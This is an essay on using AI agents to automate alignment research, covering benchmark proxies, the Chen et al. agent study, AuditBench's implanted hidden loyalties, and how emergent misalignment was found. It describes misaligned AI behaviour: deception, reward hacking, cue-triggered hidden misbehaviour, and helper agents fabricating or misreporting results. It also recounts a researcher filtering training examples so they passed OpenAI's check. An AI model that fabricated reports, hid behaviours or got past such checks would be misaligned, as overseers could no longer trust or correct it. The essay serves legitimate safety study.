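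A measure can also saturate, so that it no longer separates good methods from better ones. At a PGR of 0.97, almost nothing is left to gain on the chat task. Saturation can also happen well before the score reaches its maximum. For two of their ten failures, Chen and colleagues took methods from different points on the leaderboard and tested them with Petri, a tool in which one model holds conversations with another to draw out bad behaviour. Methods from the middle of the leaderboard improved behaviour almost as much as the top method, so the agents' climb through the upper half had raised the benchmark score but done little for behaviour in open conversation.

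### Failures that have no benchmark

Some failures have no measure because they are new or rare. If a model does something dangerous once in a million conversations, a benchmark with 200 test cases drawn from ordinary use would have about a 0.02% chance of including an instance. A team would need about three million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing one. A company with many millions of users would see the failure regularly, but agents would have no score to improve.

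Chen and colleagues suggest three lines of research:

- Train a model to forecast failures. It would learn from past generations of models, using what developers knew about one generation to predict what went wrong in the next.
- Develop better ways to estimate very small probabilities, so that agents could reduce a risk that they hardly ever observe directly.
- Build a system that turns a few transcripts of a new failure into a full evaluation. The test should be realistic, trigger the behaviour reliably and be hard for the model to recognise as a test.

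The forecaster is the most ambitious of these, and it would have little training data, because there have been few generations of capable models and the records include only failures that somebody noticed. Its predictions might still be useful as a list of things to look for.

Turning transcripts into evaluations looks more practical, but it can start only after a person or a monitor has spotted the failure. The system would also have to guess which features of the transcripts matter. Suppose the sycophancy team receives three conversations in which a model praised users for stopping their medication. If the system generates 200 variations that differ only in the name of the drug, agents may train the model to be careful about medicine but still praise reckless investments.

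Other failures may take too long to measure. Chen and colleagues' agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took about 30 minutes to train. A failure that appears only after a model has worked on its own for several days would allow far fewer attempts. Chen and colleagues propose looking for quick measures that predict the slow ones. This adds another point at which the score can fail to reflect alignment, since the quick measure would be a proxy for the slow one, which is itself only a proxy for alignment.

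### Whether a poor number is better than none

Some researchers think alignment should have more scores of this kind. *takes on automating alignment* recommends first trying to turn alignment tasks into something agents can hill-climb. For a project that filters harmful examples out of training data, the post suggests measuring the reduction in misalignment per example removed. But a ratio like this is easy to get wrong. A method that removed only the single worst example might score better than one that removed a thousand and fixed the problem.

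*Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) made a more developed proposal for alignment auditing, the investigation of a model for hidden or unwanted behaviour. Researchers would train models with known hidden problems and give an auditing agent various tools to find them. A tool would count as progress if it helped the agent succeed more often. Marks thought this would help newcomers decide what to work on and reduce the field's dependence on the opinions of a few prominent people.

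Richard Ngo disagreed strongly, replying that bad metrics are worse than none because they lead people astray, and that the bigger a scientific advance is, the harder it is to say beforehand which problems it should solve. Nobody could have listed the puzzles in biology that the theory of evolution would solve without more or less having the theory already. Marks agreed that bad metrics are worse than none, but said that critics should then explain what is wrong with his metric.

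Ngo was worried about junior researchers, but his argument may apply even more to agents. A junior researcher who doubts a metric can complain to her supervisor or work on something else, while an agent told to raise a number will usually keep trying to raise it. But Marks is right that this is a reason to examine each measure rather than to have none.

Another commenter, Ryan Greenblatt, did examine this one, and his largest concern was that the test models would not resemble the misaligned systems that worry him most, because current models are bad at keeping their aims secret. Good test models also take a lot of work to build. Marks estimated that an early one took 8 to 12 months of full-time work, although he thought he could make another in 1.5 to 3 months.

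By March 2026, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) had released 56 models with implanted behaviours, such as hidden loyalties, which the models do not confess to when asked. This largely answers the objection about cost. It does not answer Greenblatt's, because an implanted behaviour may be easier to find than one that develops during ordinary training. Marks himself wanted tests on problems that had arisen naturally, such as the sycophancy that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o.

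### Checks before the agents start

The easiest check is to read the data. Before Chen and colleagues accepted a benchmark, they read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses to check whether the labels were correct and whether the responses showed the failure itself rather than a misunderstanding of the question. In the sycophancy project, a model might change its answer because the simulated user's objection reads like a new question. Someone who spent an afternoon reading the responses would probably notice this.

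The lead should also try to score well on the measure without solving the problem. The sycophancy team's first score fails this check, because a model that never changed its answers would score well. She could add cases in which the user is right, count how often the model accepts the correction, and then check how well a model scores if it refuses to answer. The agents will probably find tricks she didn't think of, but she can at least remove the obvious ones.

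The measure also needs room for improvement and enough test cases to detect it. Chen and colleagues used a benchmark only if the untrained model scored between 5% and 90%. A score near zero may mean that the model lacks the ability being tested, so better alignment won't help. They also required at least 25 separately graded cases, which is a low minimum when agents will try many methods. On a test with 200 yes-or-no questions, a model whose true score is 50% will typically score three or four points above or below that by chance. If agents submit 150 equally good methods and the errors are independent, the highest score will be about nine points too high. The lead should therefore retest the winning method on fresh questions before trusting its score.

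The same arithmetic applies to limits on side effects. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly reduced a model's general abilities, but with 200 to 300 questions per test, their check could detect only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten methods they reported passed, although each lowered scores on an instruction-following test, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. A lead who considers a ten-point loss unacceptable would need a larger test to detect it.

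She also needs a held-out benchmark that the agents can't access. Chen and colleagues required theirs to test the same underlying failure on a different kind of material. The failure has to be the same because a model that lies under pressure may need a different fix from one that lies because it was told to, so a sound method for the first could fail a test of the second. Chen and colleagues blocked access to the held-out data through the operating system instead of relying on instructions to the agents.

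Finally, the lead should decide how each test will be used. She could run an open-ended audit every day and stop the agents once its results no longer improve, which would avoid running them for gains that exist only on the benchmark. But she would then have used the audit to choose the stopping point, so she would need another test, not used in any choice, to measure how well the final method works.

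## Choosing which approaches to try on a set problem

Once a team has a problem and a score, it has to decide which methods to try. The sycophancy team could write new training dialogues or repair the reward model. If it can run only one experiment this month, it needs someone who can guess which method will work, but if its agents can run a hundred experiments this week, it may not need that guess.

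### The ten-failure study

Chen and colleagues tested fairly directly whether agents need people to choose their approaches. They had agents fix ten failures, one at a time: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, concealing uncertainty, and reward hacking, in which a model exploits a proxy for a goal instead of doing what the user wants. For each failure, they picked a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters) with plenty of room to improve.

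Four "librarian" agents began each run by searching the literature and writing a shared survey with a recipe for each published method. Five AARs, each powered by Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel. In each round, an AAR read the survey and the leaderboard, ranked a few candidate methods, and wrote up its top choice as a short paper before it had any results. A monitor read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers. The AAR then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, sent it to a separate evaluator for scoring, and posted the result where the other AARs could read it. The rounds continued for up to 48 hours, or until the scores levelled off.

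The agents were trying to raise the geometric mean of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks, so one weak result lowered the score a lot. A method that closed 90%, 90% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks would score only 34%.

The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark. The methods the researchers picked for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced the failure in almost all the open-ended Petri audits.

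The researchers also tested a case closer to real use, in which a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, helped to align a stronger one, an early version of Opus 4.8 without most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5's best solution scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. That solution used only about 2,400 training examples. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for that audit directly, while Anthropic's own training has to address far more than ten failures. People had also chosen much of the approach beforehand, since Sonnet 5 could write training data but not change the training method.

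### Human ideas against the agents' best

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues implemented each idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

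The headline figures for deception make the difference between agents and people look larger than it was. Anthropic reports that agents closed 85% of the gap, averaged over several runs, and that people closed 20%, but the human figure is the average of six proposals. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human one, which would put the best human idea at around 60% to 70%.

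Those two methods were also similar. Both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives to a plain question, using its own honest answers as the targets. The human researcher's version concentrated on prompts where the model had given in to pressure. The agent's version added pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, so that the model would not learn to contradict whatever it read. In this case, at least, the agent seems to have won more by refining the approach than by choosing a better one.

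The people were at a clear disadvantage because they could not test and revise their ideas. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for damage to the model's general abilities. A researcher who had seen such a result might have fixed the problem in an afternoon. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so luck inflates it. Chen and colleagues accept both points and do not treat this as a direct comparison. They add that researchers at the leading AI companies, with more time and resources, might have had stronger ideas.

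The difference in cost is easier to interpret. An AAR costs about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Running five AARs for the full 48 hours would therefore cost about $960, not counting the GPUs, while eight hours of a researcher's work on a single idea would cost $1,200. Even if the best human idea were as good as the agents' best method, a lab would have to identify it, and each human idea costs more than a whole AAR run.

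### Whether a human starting point helps

A research lead is more likely to wonder whether to tell agents where to start than to make people compete with them. Chen and colleagues tested this by comparing 30 new runs, each starting from one of the human ideas, with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. They instructed the agents in the new runs to implement the human idea faithfully, then improve it, and to abandon it only if another approach clearly did better after a fair trial. The two sets of runs reached similar scores.

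The researchers then tried giving a team several human ideas at once. On jailbreaks, they ran seven teams with no human idea, seven in which all five agents shared one, and seven in which each agent started from a different one. Neither kind of guidance helped, and the unguided teams finished slightly ahead by a margin well within the noise. Starting from five different ideas made the search more varied at first, but the difference disappeared after about 20 methods. By the second half of the run, teams of all three kinds were working mostly within one family of methods.

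This is the best evidence so far that agents can choose approaches without an experienced researcher's guidance. But the unguided agents still had a good deal of human help. Every run began with a survey of the human literature, which reflects years of researchers' taste in what is worth trying. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only whether it matters that a person sets the direction, not whether human ideas help. When they ran agents on sycophancy without internet access, those with the survey closed 29.4% of the gap and those without it closed 20.7%. They ran each condition only once, and repeated runs differ by more than the difference between those two results, so the survey's importance is still uncertain. If the survey does matter, agents may need more guidance on new problems with little literature.

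People had also chosen the benchmarks, and the agents' briefing named each one and gave a hint about what would improve scores on it. This narrowed the choice of approach. For example, an agent that knows a test rewards answers supported by the source document already has a fair idea of what to train.

The benefit of a good starting idea also depends on the length of the run. A good idea saves a few early attempts, which may make no difference by the end of a run of 150 attempts but could make a large difference in a project that can make only five.

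Wen and colleagues' weak-to-strong agents made much less progress without different starting suggestions, which seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' results. But those suggestions were deliberately vague, and detailed guidance hurt Wen and colleagues' agents too. Chen and colleagues' unguided agents also had a survey full of possible starting points. It seems reasonable for a lead to make sure her agents start with varied material and not to spend much time choosing specific ideas for them.

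### Convergence and its costs

The agents' approaches soon became less varied, and agents working on the same failure tended to settle on whatever method dominated the literature. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variant of a published technique. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

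Chen and colleagues found no sign that this convergence hurt the scores. Teams that explored more widely did not do better, and a typical run reached about 80% of its final score in the first quarter of its attempts. On jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, the agents began by training on example answers but switched to preference optimisation when it worked better. A sensible researcher would also converge to some extent after finding something that works.

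Agents that settle on the wrong family of methods may never find out. An experiment on sycophancy by Chen and colleagues shows how much this could limit their progress, although it was designed to answer a different question. The researchers restricted one team to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, but let it construct any examples. That team proposed more methods than any other but closed at most 4.5% of the gap. A second team could also train the model to match the probabilities that a frozen copy of itself assigns to each word, and it reached 18.7%. A team with no restrictions reached 26.4%.

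These were single runs on one failure, but the difference is large. The restricted team made plenty of attempts, and searching among training examples still did not make up for the missing training objective. People imposed the restriction in this experiment, but a team of agents that all follow the same literature could impose a similar one on itself.

One remedy is to make the agents propose less obvious methods. In two further runs, the researchers had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search the web and reject any proposal it did not find surprising enough. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 out of 100 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking. The human ideas had averaged 36 and 41, so by this measure they were no more original than what the agents produced without the filter, although a model judged originality.

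The more novel methods did at least as well on the benchmarks, but their results under Petri were mixed. The novel method was much safer than the ordinary one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy, where it was barely better than no training at all. A lead could reasonably run one team under a novelty requirement alongside an ordinary team, provided she compares each team's best method on a test that neither team optimised for.

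### Search against taste

Volume can replace taste when an agent can try enough ideas. Suppose that each idea an agent tries has a 2% chance of working, and that a researcher with good taste would pick ideas with a 6% chance. The chance of at least one success in *n* independent trials is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance that any one idea works. With 20 trials, the chance of solving the problem is 33% without taste and 71% with it. With 200 trials, both chances exceed 98%, so taste makes little difference.

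Tripling the chance that each idea works is worth roughly the same as tripling the number of ideas tried. A team that can easily go from 20 trials to 200 therefore gains more than it would by hiring someone whose ideas are three times as likely to work. Leike's suggestion that agents can make up for missing taste by trying many things rests on this arithmetic.

This calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If 200 trials are really variations on 20 ideas, the chance of success falls back towards 33%. Models repeat themselves a lot. When Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had a model write 4,000 short ideas on each of several topics, only about 200 per topic (5%) were left after they removed near-duplicates. Later attempts may also add little for other reasons. When Chen and colleagues ran twelve agents for a week on a model with 72 billion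 parameters, the agents submitted their best method 80 hours before the end, and none of the next 112 submissions beat it.

The calculation also assumes that the team can tell which ideas work. Suppose instead that the test passes every idea that works, but also 5% of those that do not. Among 200 ideas with a 2% chance each, about 4 will work. Of the other 196, about 10 will pass anyway. The team then has about 14 apparent successes, most of them false.

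| Chance that an idea works | Ideas tried | Chance of at least one real success | Real successes expected | False successes expected | Share of apparent successes that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 33% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 29% |
| 6% | 20 | 71% | 1.2 | 0.9 | 56% |
| 2% | 200 | 98% | 4 | 9.8 | 29% |
| 6% | 200 | over 99.9% | 12 | 9.4 | 56% |

The last column does not change with the number of trials, because more trials produce more real and false successes in the same proportion. Running more trials therefore does not make any one apparent success more believable. Better taste makes each one more believable because a researcher who starts with better ideas has fewer bad ones that could pass the test by mistake, though nearly half of her apparent successes are still false.

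A second test helps more and takes only 14 extra evaluations. If the team retests its 14 apparent successes on a test with the same error rate but unrelated errors, the 4 real successes and an average of about 0.5 false ones should pass, so about 89% of those that pass will be real. But if half of the false successes exploit a flaw that both tests share, such as giving credit for refusing everything, about 5 false successes will pass, and fewer than half of those that pass will be real.

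When search takes little effort, it therefore becomes more valuable to tell real successes from false ones, and in particular to design a second test that does not share the first one's flaws. Chen and colleagues could do this because they had several benchmarks and an auditing tool for the failures they studied. On a hard-to-supervise task, the second test may be another panel of reviewers with the same blind spots as the first. The team would then not know its error rate either, so it could not fill in the table.

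Taste also keeps its value when each trial takes a lot of people's time. If an experiment takes 100 hours of a person's time, 200 of them take about ten working years, so the rows for 20 trials or fewer apply. Taste would matter less if agents could do the work with less human time, or if models could predict outcomes well enough to rule out bad ideas before anyone tests them.

### Model ideas and human ideas compared

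The calculation assumed that a good researcher's ideas are more likely to work than a model's. The evidence for this is weaker than one might expect, and the first large study seemed to suggest the opposite. In 2024, Si and colleagues had 49 researchers in natural language processing each write one idea for a new way of prompting language models, and had an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produce ideas on the same topics. A model rewrote all the ideas in the same style, and 79 experts reviewed them without knowing their source. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that the model's ideas scored 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The model's ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but the difference was not statistically significant.

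The comparison between the agent and people was partly a comparison of selection methods. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of benchmarks, notes that the agent sampled many ideas while each person contributed only one. A researcher with 200 distinct ideas and a way to rank them might also have submitted something more novel.

The follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), tested whether the ideas worked. Si and colleagues randomly assigned 24 of the model's ideas and 19 of the human ones to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea and wrote a short paper on the results. The researchers could adjust details of the experiment but not the core method. Other experts then reviewed the papers blind. The average overall score of the model's ideas fell from 5.38 before the experiments to 3.41 afterwards, while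 the average for the human ideas fell less, from 4.60 to 3.97.

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas, but the final difference was not significant when each idea counted once, so the study does not establish that the human ideas were better. It gives stronger evidence that experts had overrated the model's ideas from the proposals alone. One proposal impressed them partly because it promised a study with native speakers of several languages. To save time and money, the researcher who carried it out had a model do the rating instead, and a reviewer then criticised the paper for lacking human evaluation. Researchers replaced human evaluations in this way for six of the model's ideas, but removing all six did not change the conclusions.

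In most cases, the scores before and after the experiments were only weakly related. Experts who had read a written proposal could predict little about how the project would turn out, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to use human taste to filter models' ideas. The study covered only prompting methods and an old model. Newer models may propose ideas that hold up better, but it is less obvious why reviewers would have improved.

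*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) later examined how varied models' ideas are. The researchers took 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences, identified the earlier work each had built on, and asked nine models to propose new ideas from that same work. Another model then sorted the human and model ideas by type. About 12% of the human ideas started from a perceived need to connect separate bodies of work, compared with 47% to 64% of the models' ideas. People more often replaced one faulty component of a method or separated two mechanisms that earlier work had confused.

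The two models tested with extra reasoning made even more proposals of the connecting kind, and giving models summaries of the full papers did not help. The comparison was not a blind review and does not show that the models' ideas were worse. The human ideas had also passed peer review or at least been published, while each model had one attempt. But the results suggest why many samples from a model may amount to few independent trials.

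*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combined both kinds of comparison. The researchers gave agents the literature of four computing fields up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and checked how often these matched what researchers in those fields published in 2026. The proposals matched the papers' ideas only about 18% as often as the papers matched one another. When the team generated up to 17 times as many proposals, the matches levelled off well below the human rate. These agents had no experimental results to learn from, so the finding does not contradict the success of agents that have such results.

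Zhong and colleagues conclude that models are better at finding the problems a field works on than at turning them into concrete approaches. That would be a reason to keep people involved in choosing approaches, but the evidence is mixed. Of the two models they analysed in detail, DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell further behind humans on approaches and plans than on problems, but Llama 4 Scout reached roughly a third of the human rate on all three. Of the six models tested, Llama 4 Scout also matched the most human ideas but got the lowest ratings from reviewers, so matching what people publish is a doubtful measure of quality.

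Their blind review is more useful. Eleven reviewers assessed 192 documents, half of them proposals by models and half papers from 2026. On a scale of 0 to 100, the proposals scored only 4 points lower than the papers on presentation, but 20 points lower on whether reviewers expected the idea to succeed. The gap in expected success was 26 points for proposals with no counterpart among the papers and 15 for those with one. This is evidence against the view that models' unusual ideas are opportunities people have missed.

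The reviewers correctly identified 86% of the model-written proposals, but they also suspected that a model had written 39% of the human papers, so prejudice against models may explain part of the gap. Nobody ran the proposed experiments, so the reviewers were only predicting which ideas would succeed. The experts in the 2025 study did this badly, although they erred in the models' favour.

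## Interpreting unexpected results

In the sycophancy project, the trained model abandoned fewer correct answers but unexpectedly began to argue with users who were right. The team can treat this surprise as a bug, as noise, as a real but minor effect, or as a new question that deserves separate work. If it dismisses a real effect as a bug, it may miss the project's most important finding, but it can't investigate every oddity and still finish. An agent that only has to raise the score may not face this choice, because the score rose despite the new behavior.

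### Four checks on a surprising result

The easiest check is to rerun the experiment. Suppose the original model wrongly rejected 5 of 50 valid corrections and the newly trained one rejected 12. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in sixteen, so a team that looked at 20 side measures should expect about one to look this odd by chance. A test on 500 new corrections would show whether the difference is real. The team should also repeat the training with a different random seed, since a single run can turn out strangely, and read some of the transcripts, since the grader may be counting polite agreement as an argument.

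If the effect persists, the team needs a control, such as a second model trained on the same number of dialogues, of the same length, in which nobody disagrees. If that model also argues with users, the disagreements in the first model's training dialogues are probably not the cause.

Next, the team should list rival explanations. Here the model may still weigh reasons but require them to be too strong, or it may have learned to disagree regardless of what the user says.

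The last check is to test a prediction on which the explanations differ. One way is to vary how good the user's reason is. A model that still weighs reasons should give way more often to a proof than to a bare assertion, while one that has learned to disagree should resist both about equally. Adding more valid corrections to the training data would be a poor test, because it might fix the problem under either explanation.

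Agents can already do most of the work of rerunning experiments, and they can run a control once someone has specified it. It is less clear whether they can notice that a result needs explaining or think of the right alternative explanation.

### How researchers found emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a surprising effect in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after training OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not disclosing them. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original model almost never did.

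Betley recounts in *Finding emergent misalignment* that the team was originally studying whether a model can describe behaviour it has learned in training, and that insecure code was a low-priority leftover from that project. OpenAI's automatic check had rejected the training file. Betley removed examples with giveaway names such as "evil_payload", had GPT-4o rate how suspicious the others looked, and searched for the threshold that kept the most examples while still passing the check. While trying out the trained model, he asked how aligned it was with human values, and it gave itself a much lower rating than the original model gave itself.

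The model's low self-rating might have meant very little. Betley told his colleague Anna Sztyber, who suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe, and it refused. A less curious team might have been reassured and stopped there, but Betley and his colleagues asked the model for three thoughts about humans and AIs, and after some attempts it gave a clearly misaligned answer.

Betley thinks the team was very lucky. The final wording of the "three thoughts" question gets a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time, so someone who asked it ten times would have had a 40% chance of seeing one. The effect is very weak with 2,000 training examples, so a stricter check at OpenAI might have hidden it. Betley also doesn't know why he asked about human values in an experiment about code.

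The team then had to rule out more ordinary explanations. Owain Evans, who directs the non-profit TruthfulAI and worked on the study, described two of the controls in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. Roytburg and Shi (2026) summarise two further tests in *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research*.

| Duller explanation | What it predicts | What the team found |
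|---|---|---|
| Any extra training on code does this | Secure code would have the same effect | Secure code caused no misalignment |
| Writing insecure code does this in any context | The effect would remain when users ask for flawed code | The effect mostly disappeared |
| The training worked like a jailbreak | The model would help with harmful requests | The model still refused them |
| The model is copying a pattern in the examples | Putting the examples in the prompt would have the same effect | Examples in the prompt did not cause broad misalignment |

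The second control is the most informative, because the assistant still writes flawed code and only the user's request changes. It suggests that the model learned from the deception rather than from the code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and found the largest change on a test of deception, which fits this reading.

Even this control showed less than it first seemed to, because a control can only rule out effects that somebody tests for. The team later found that models trained on requested insecure code can look aligned in ordinary tests but still misbehave when the prompt contains certain cues from the training data.

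Reruns can mislead too. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that training on insecure code made models from all four families it tested less aligned. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* tested 12 open models with two random seeds each, and found the effect on both seeds in only two models, both very large. If Betley had checked his result on one small open model, he would probably have concluded it was a fluke. A rerun should therefore repeat the original conditions before any are changed.

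Other groups soon studied the effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) extended the finding to reasoning models, other kinds of training data and models without safety training. Evans says researchers still can't fully explain why the effect happens.

### Agents with an open-ended question

Betley's team had to decide what its result meant without a score to guide it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, put agents in a similar position. They gave two agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one paper per agent, and asked each paper's authors to review the agent's work as a conference submission. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to GPUs. The agents did all the engineering and ran hundreds of experiments and robustness checks,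 but the reviewers rejected both submissions, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The paper that scored 1 was about models that make predictions from tables of data. The agent had to build a detector that warns when such a model is becoming less accurate on new data, preferably by using the model's internals. It considered six approaches and dismissed them all within fourteen hours. With more than 100 hours left, it concluded that the internals offer no useful signal. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed tests, though he agreed from his own experience that the signals it had tried don't work. So the agent probably read its individual experiments correctly, and its mistake was to conclude that nothing else would work.

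The other paper was about whether researchers can control a model's personality by adjusting its weights. The agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The reviewer, David Demitri Africa, called the experimental choices "bizarre" and complained that the agent had apparently picked the personality traits by hand.

Africa did find one of this agent's results interesting, which was that training a model on the style of misaligned answers did not make it misaligned more broadly. He listed this as a strength, but elsewhere in his review he suspected that the small, home-made training sets largely explained the failure to produce misalignment. One way to decide between these readings would be to train the same model, with the same method, on data already known to cause emergent misalignment. If that also failed, the original experiment was too weak to show anything.

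The agents also received plenty of criticism. They submitted drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the problems that Kirgis and colleagues later raised. Over some fifteen rounds, the agents' own review system never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but never redesigned the study. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at judging research than at doing it. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

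Two cases are too few to estimate well how often agents fail. Agents that write an acceptable paper half the time would still fail twice in a row one time in four. But these papers failed by a wide margin, and when the researchers repeated the tabular project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the agent again ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. Bad luck is therefore a less likely explanation, although the repeat used the same research question.

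The design may also have made the agents look worse than they were. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Africa had argued months earlier that people would keep making some research judgements for a while, and several of the lead researchers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They acknowledge this and have released the reviews. The agents also had to produce a paper and could not report that they had no answer, which may have pushed the tabular agent towards its sweeping negative claim. The study is better evidence of how these agents fail than of how often newer agents will fail.

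### Which follow-up experiments models propose

Kirgis and colleagues tested whole projects, while Roytburg and Shi tested only one step, choosing follow-up experiments after a striking result. They took four recent alignment papers, hid everything except the main finding, and asked seven models to propose up to 64 experiments that the full paper might contain. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether each proposal, including its own, essentially matched a hidden experiment. A proposal could match even if it predicted the opposite result.

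Results varied more between papers than between models. Together, the models found all 8 hidden experiments in one paper and 10 of 12 in another, but only 2 of 7 in a third. Newer or larger models did not clearly do better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched or beat Claude Fable 5 on all four papers.

The hardest paper in Roytburg and Shi's test was the follow-up to emergent misalignment that looked at cues in the prompt. The paper describes models trained on a set of recipes in which only the fish recipes were poisonous. These models seemed aligned in standard tests but gave misaligned answers when a prompt mentioned fish or the sea. The seven models being tested proposed changing the proportion of poisonous recipes and checking whether further safety training removed the effect. The paper includes both experiments.

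The other five hidden experiments concerned inoculation prompting, which trains a model on bad behaviour with an instruction that asks for it, so that the behaviour doesn't appear without the instruction. The paper showed that a model trained this way can pass a standard test and still misbehave when given the right cue. No model proposed this connection. Roytburg and Shi then revealed one of the inoculation experiments to three of the models. About a quarter of the runs found the closest of the others, but none of the 35 runs found the two hardest.

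A model can depart from the human paper without showing bad taste, because a paper records only one of many reasonable paths. For example, Sonnet suggested giving the model to testers who had never seen its training data, to see whether they could discover the fish cue. The result would be useful, because a company checking someone else's model wouldn't have seen the training data either. Using the original authors' choices as the standard is therefore a limitation, which *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) shares. Roytburg and Shi had also told the models to stay close to the paper's own methods, which may have discouraged distant connections.

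Allowing 64 proposals is also generous, because a team has to run the experiments that lead nowhere too. With only four proposals, Claude Opus 4.8 matched an average of three hidden experiments on one paper and fewer than one on another. These figures are rough because they come from four papers, with four samples per setting. A commenter also showed that the researchers had wrongly flagged two models as having memorised one of the papers, and the researchers conceded that their memorisation test was poor. That error doesn't explain why all the models missed the same experiments.

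### Noticing that something is wrong

Roytburg and Shi told their models which result mattered, but in ordinary research someone has to notice it first. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would notice defects planted in real biological datasets. Agents got the same instructions for the defective and clean versions, so nothing in the prompt showed whether there was a problem. In one analysis task, the software's default setting breaks up the broad regions the agent should be measuring, yet the program runs without an error and returns results that look complete.

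Across eight models, agents got perfect scores on 60.8% of the data-checking tasks and 34.2% of the analysis tasks. A perfect score is a harsh standard, and the best overall model, GPT-6 Astra, averaged 86 out of 100 on data checking and 77 on analysis. But the errors are worrying. Agents sometimes rejected sound data, and sometimes recognised a problem but left it out of their conclusions, so a research lead who read only the conclusions wouldn't know the agent had seen it.

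A third set of tasks came closer to Betley's situation. The agent stated what it expected to find, received evidence that contradicted its prediction, and could then propose a hypothesis. Only 0.6% of these attempts got a perfect score. Of the 94 hypotheses submitted, 47% earned no credit for novelty. To earn credit, an agent had to add a substantive idea that was not obvious from the results and an experiment that could distinguish it from other explanations.

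Agents may struggle to interpret unexpected results partly because of their prior expectations. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tests for this by giving agents the same question with the original data, with the evidence removed, and with the evidence reversed. An agent that gives the same answer each time is relying on what it already believed.

The context of a long project may make this worse. *InquiTree* (2026) slipped plausible but false results into agents' experiments and recorded whether they chose to redo the study. It also showed models the same results in isolation and asked whether they were valid. It concluded that a richer context may encourage tunnel vision, because agents come to prefer a coherent story. A lead could guard against this by showing surprising results to a fresh agent that doesn't know what the team hoped to find.

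Some agents may not look for an explanation if their predictions are good enough. *EurekaBench* (2026) asked agents to find mechanisms behind scientific observations, such as the flow of an ice shelf. The best agents predicted about as accurately as human scientists, but their mechanisms were much less insightful.

### Whether people do better

People explain away or overlook anomalies too. Evans told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic had trained models to answer every request, including harmful ones, to measure dangerous abilities. These models turned out to be somewhat misaligned, and the people using them had not realised. Researchers also leave many results unchecked. *Rerunning AI safety papers on every frontier release* points out that nobody repeats some important safety experiments on the newest models. Test-makers make mistakes as well. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* had to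 drop four benchmark questions because the original data did not support the official answers.

Agents have an advantage in interpreting unexpected results because they can run checks that people would find too tedious. In the tabular project, a test on a second model seemed to reverse the main finding until the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Kirgis and colleagues also found five cases in which a helper agent had invented or misreported results. The lead agent, which had been told to double-check results, caught all five.

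More checking could also make discoveries like Betley's depend less on luck. Suppose agents compare 50 newly trained models with their originals on 1,000 unrelated questions each, using a test that wrongly flags 1% of comparisons. They will get about 500 false alarms, but if they repeat every flagged comparison on fresh samples, only about five will remain, and nobody will need to read the other 495.

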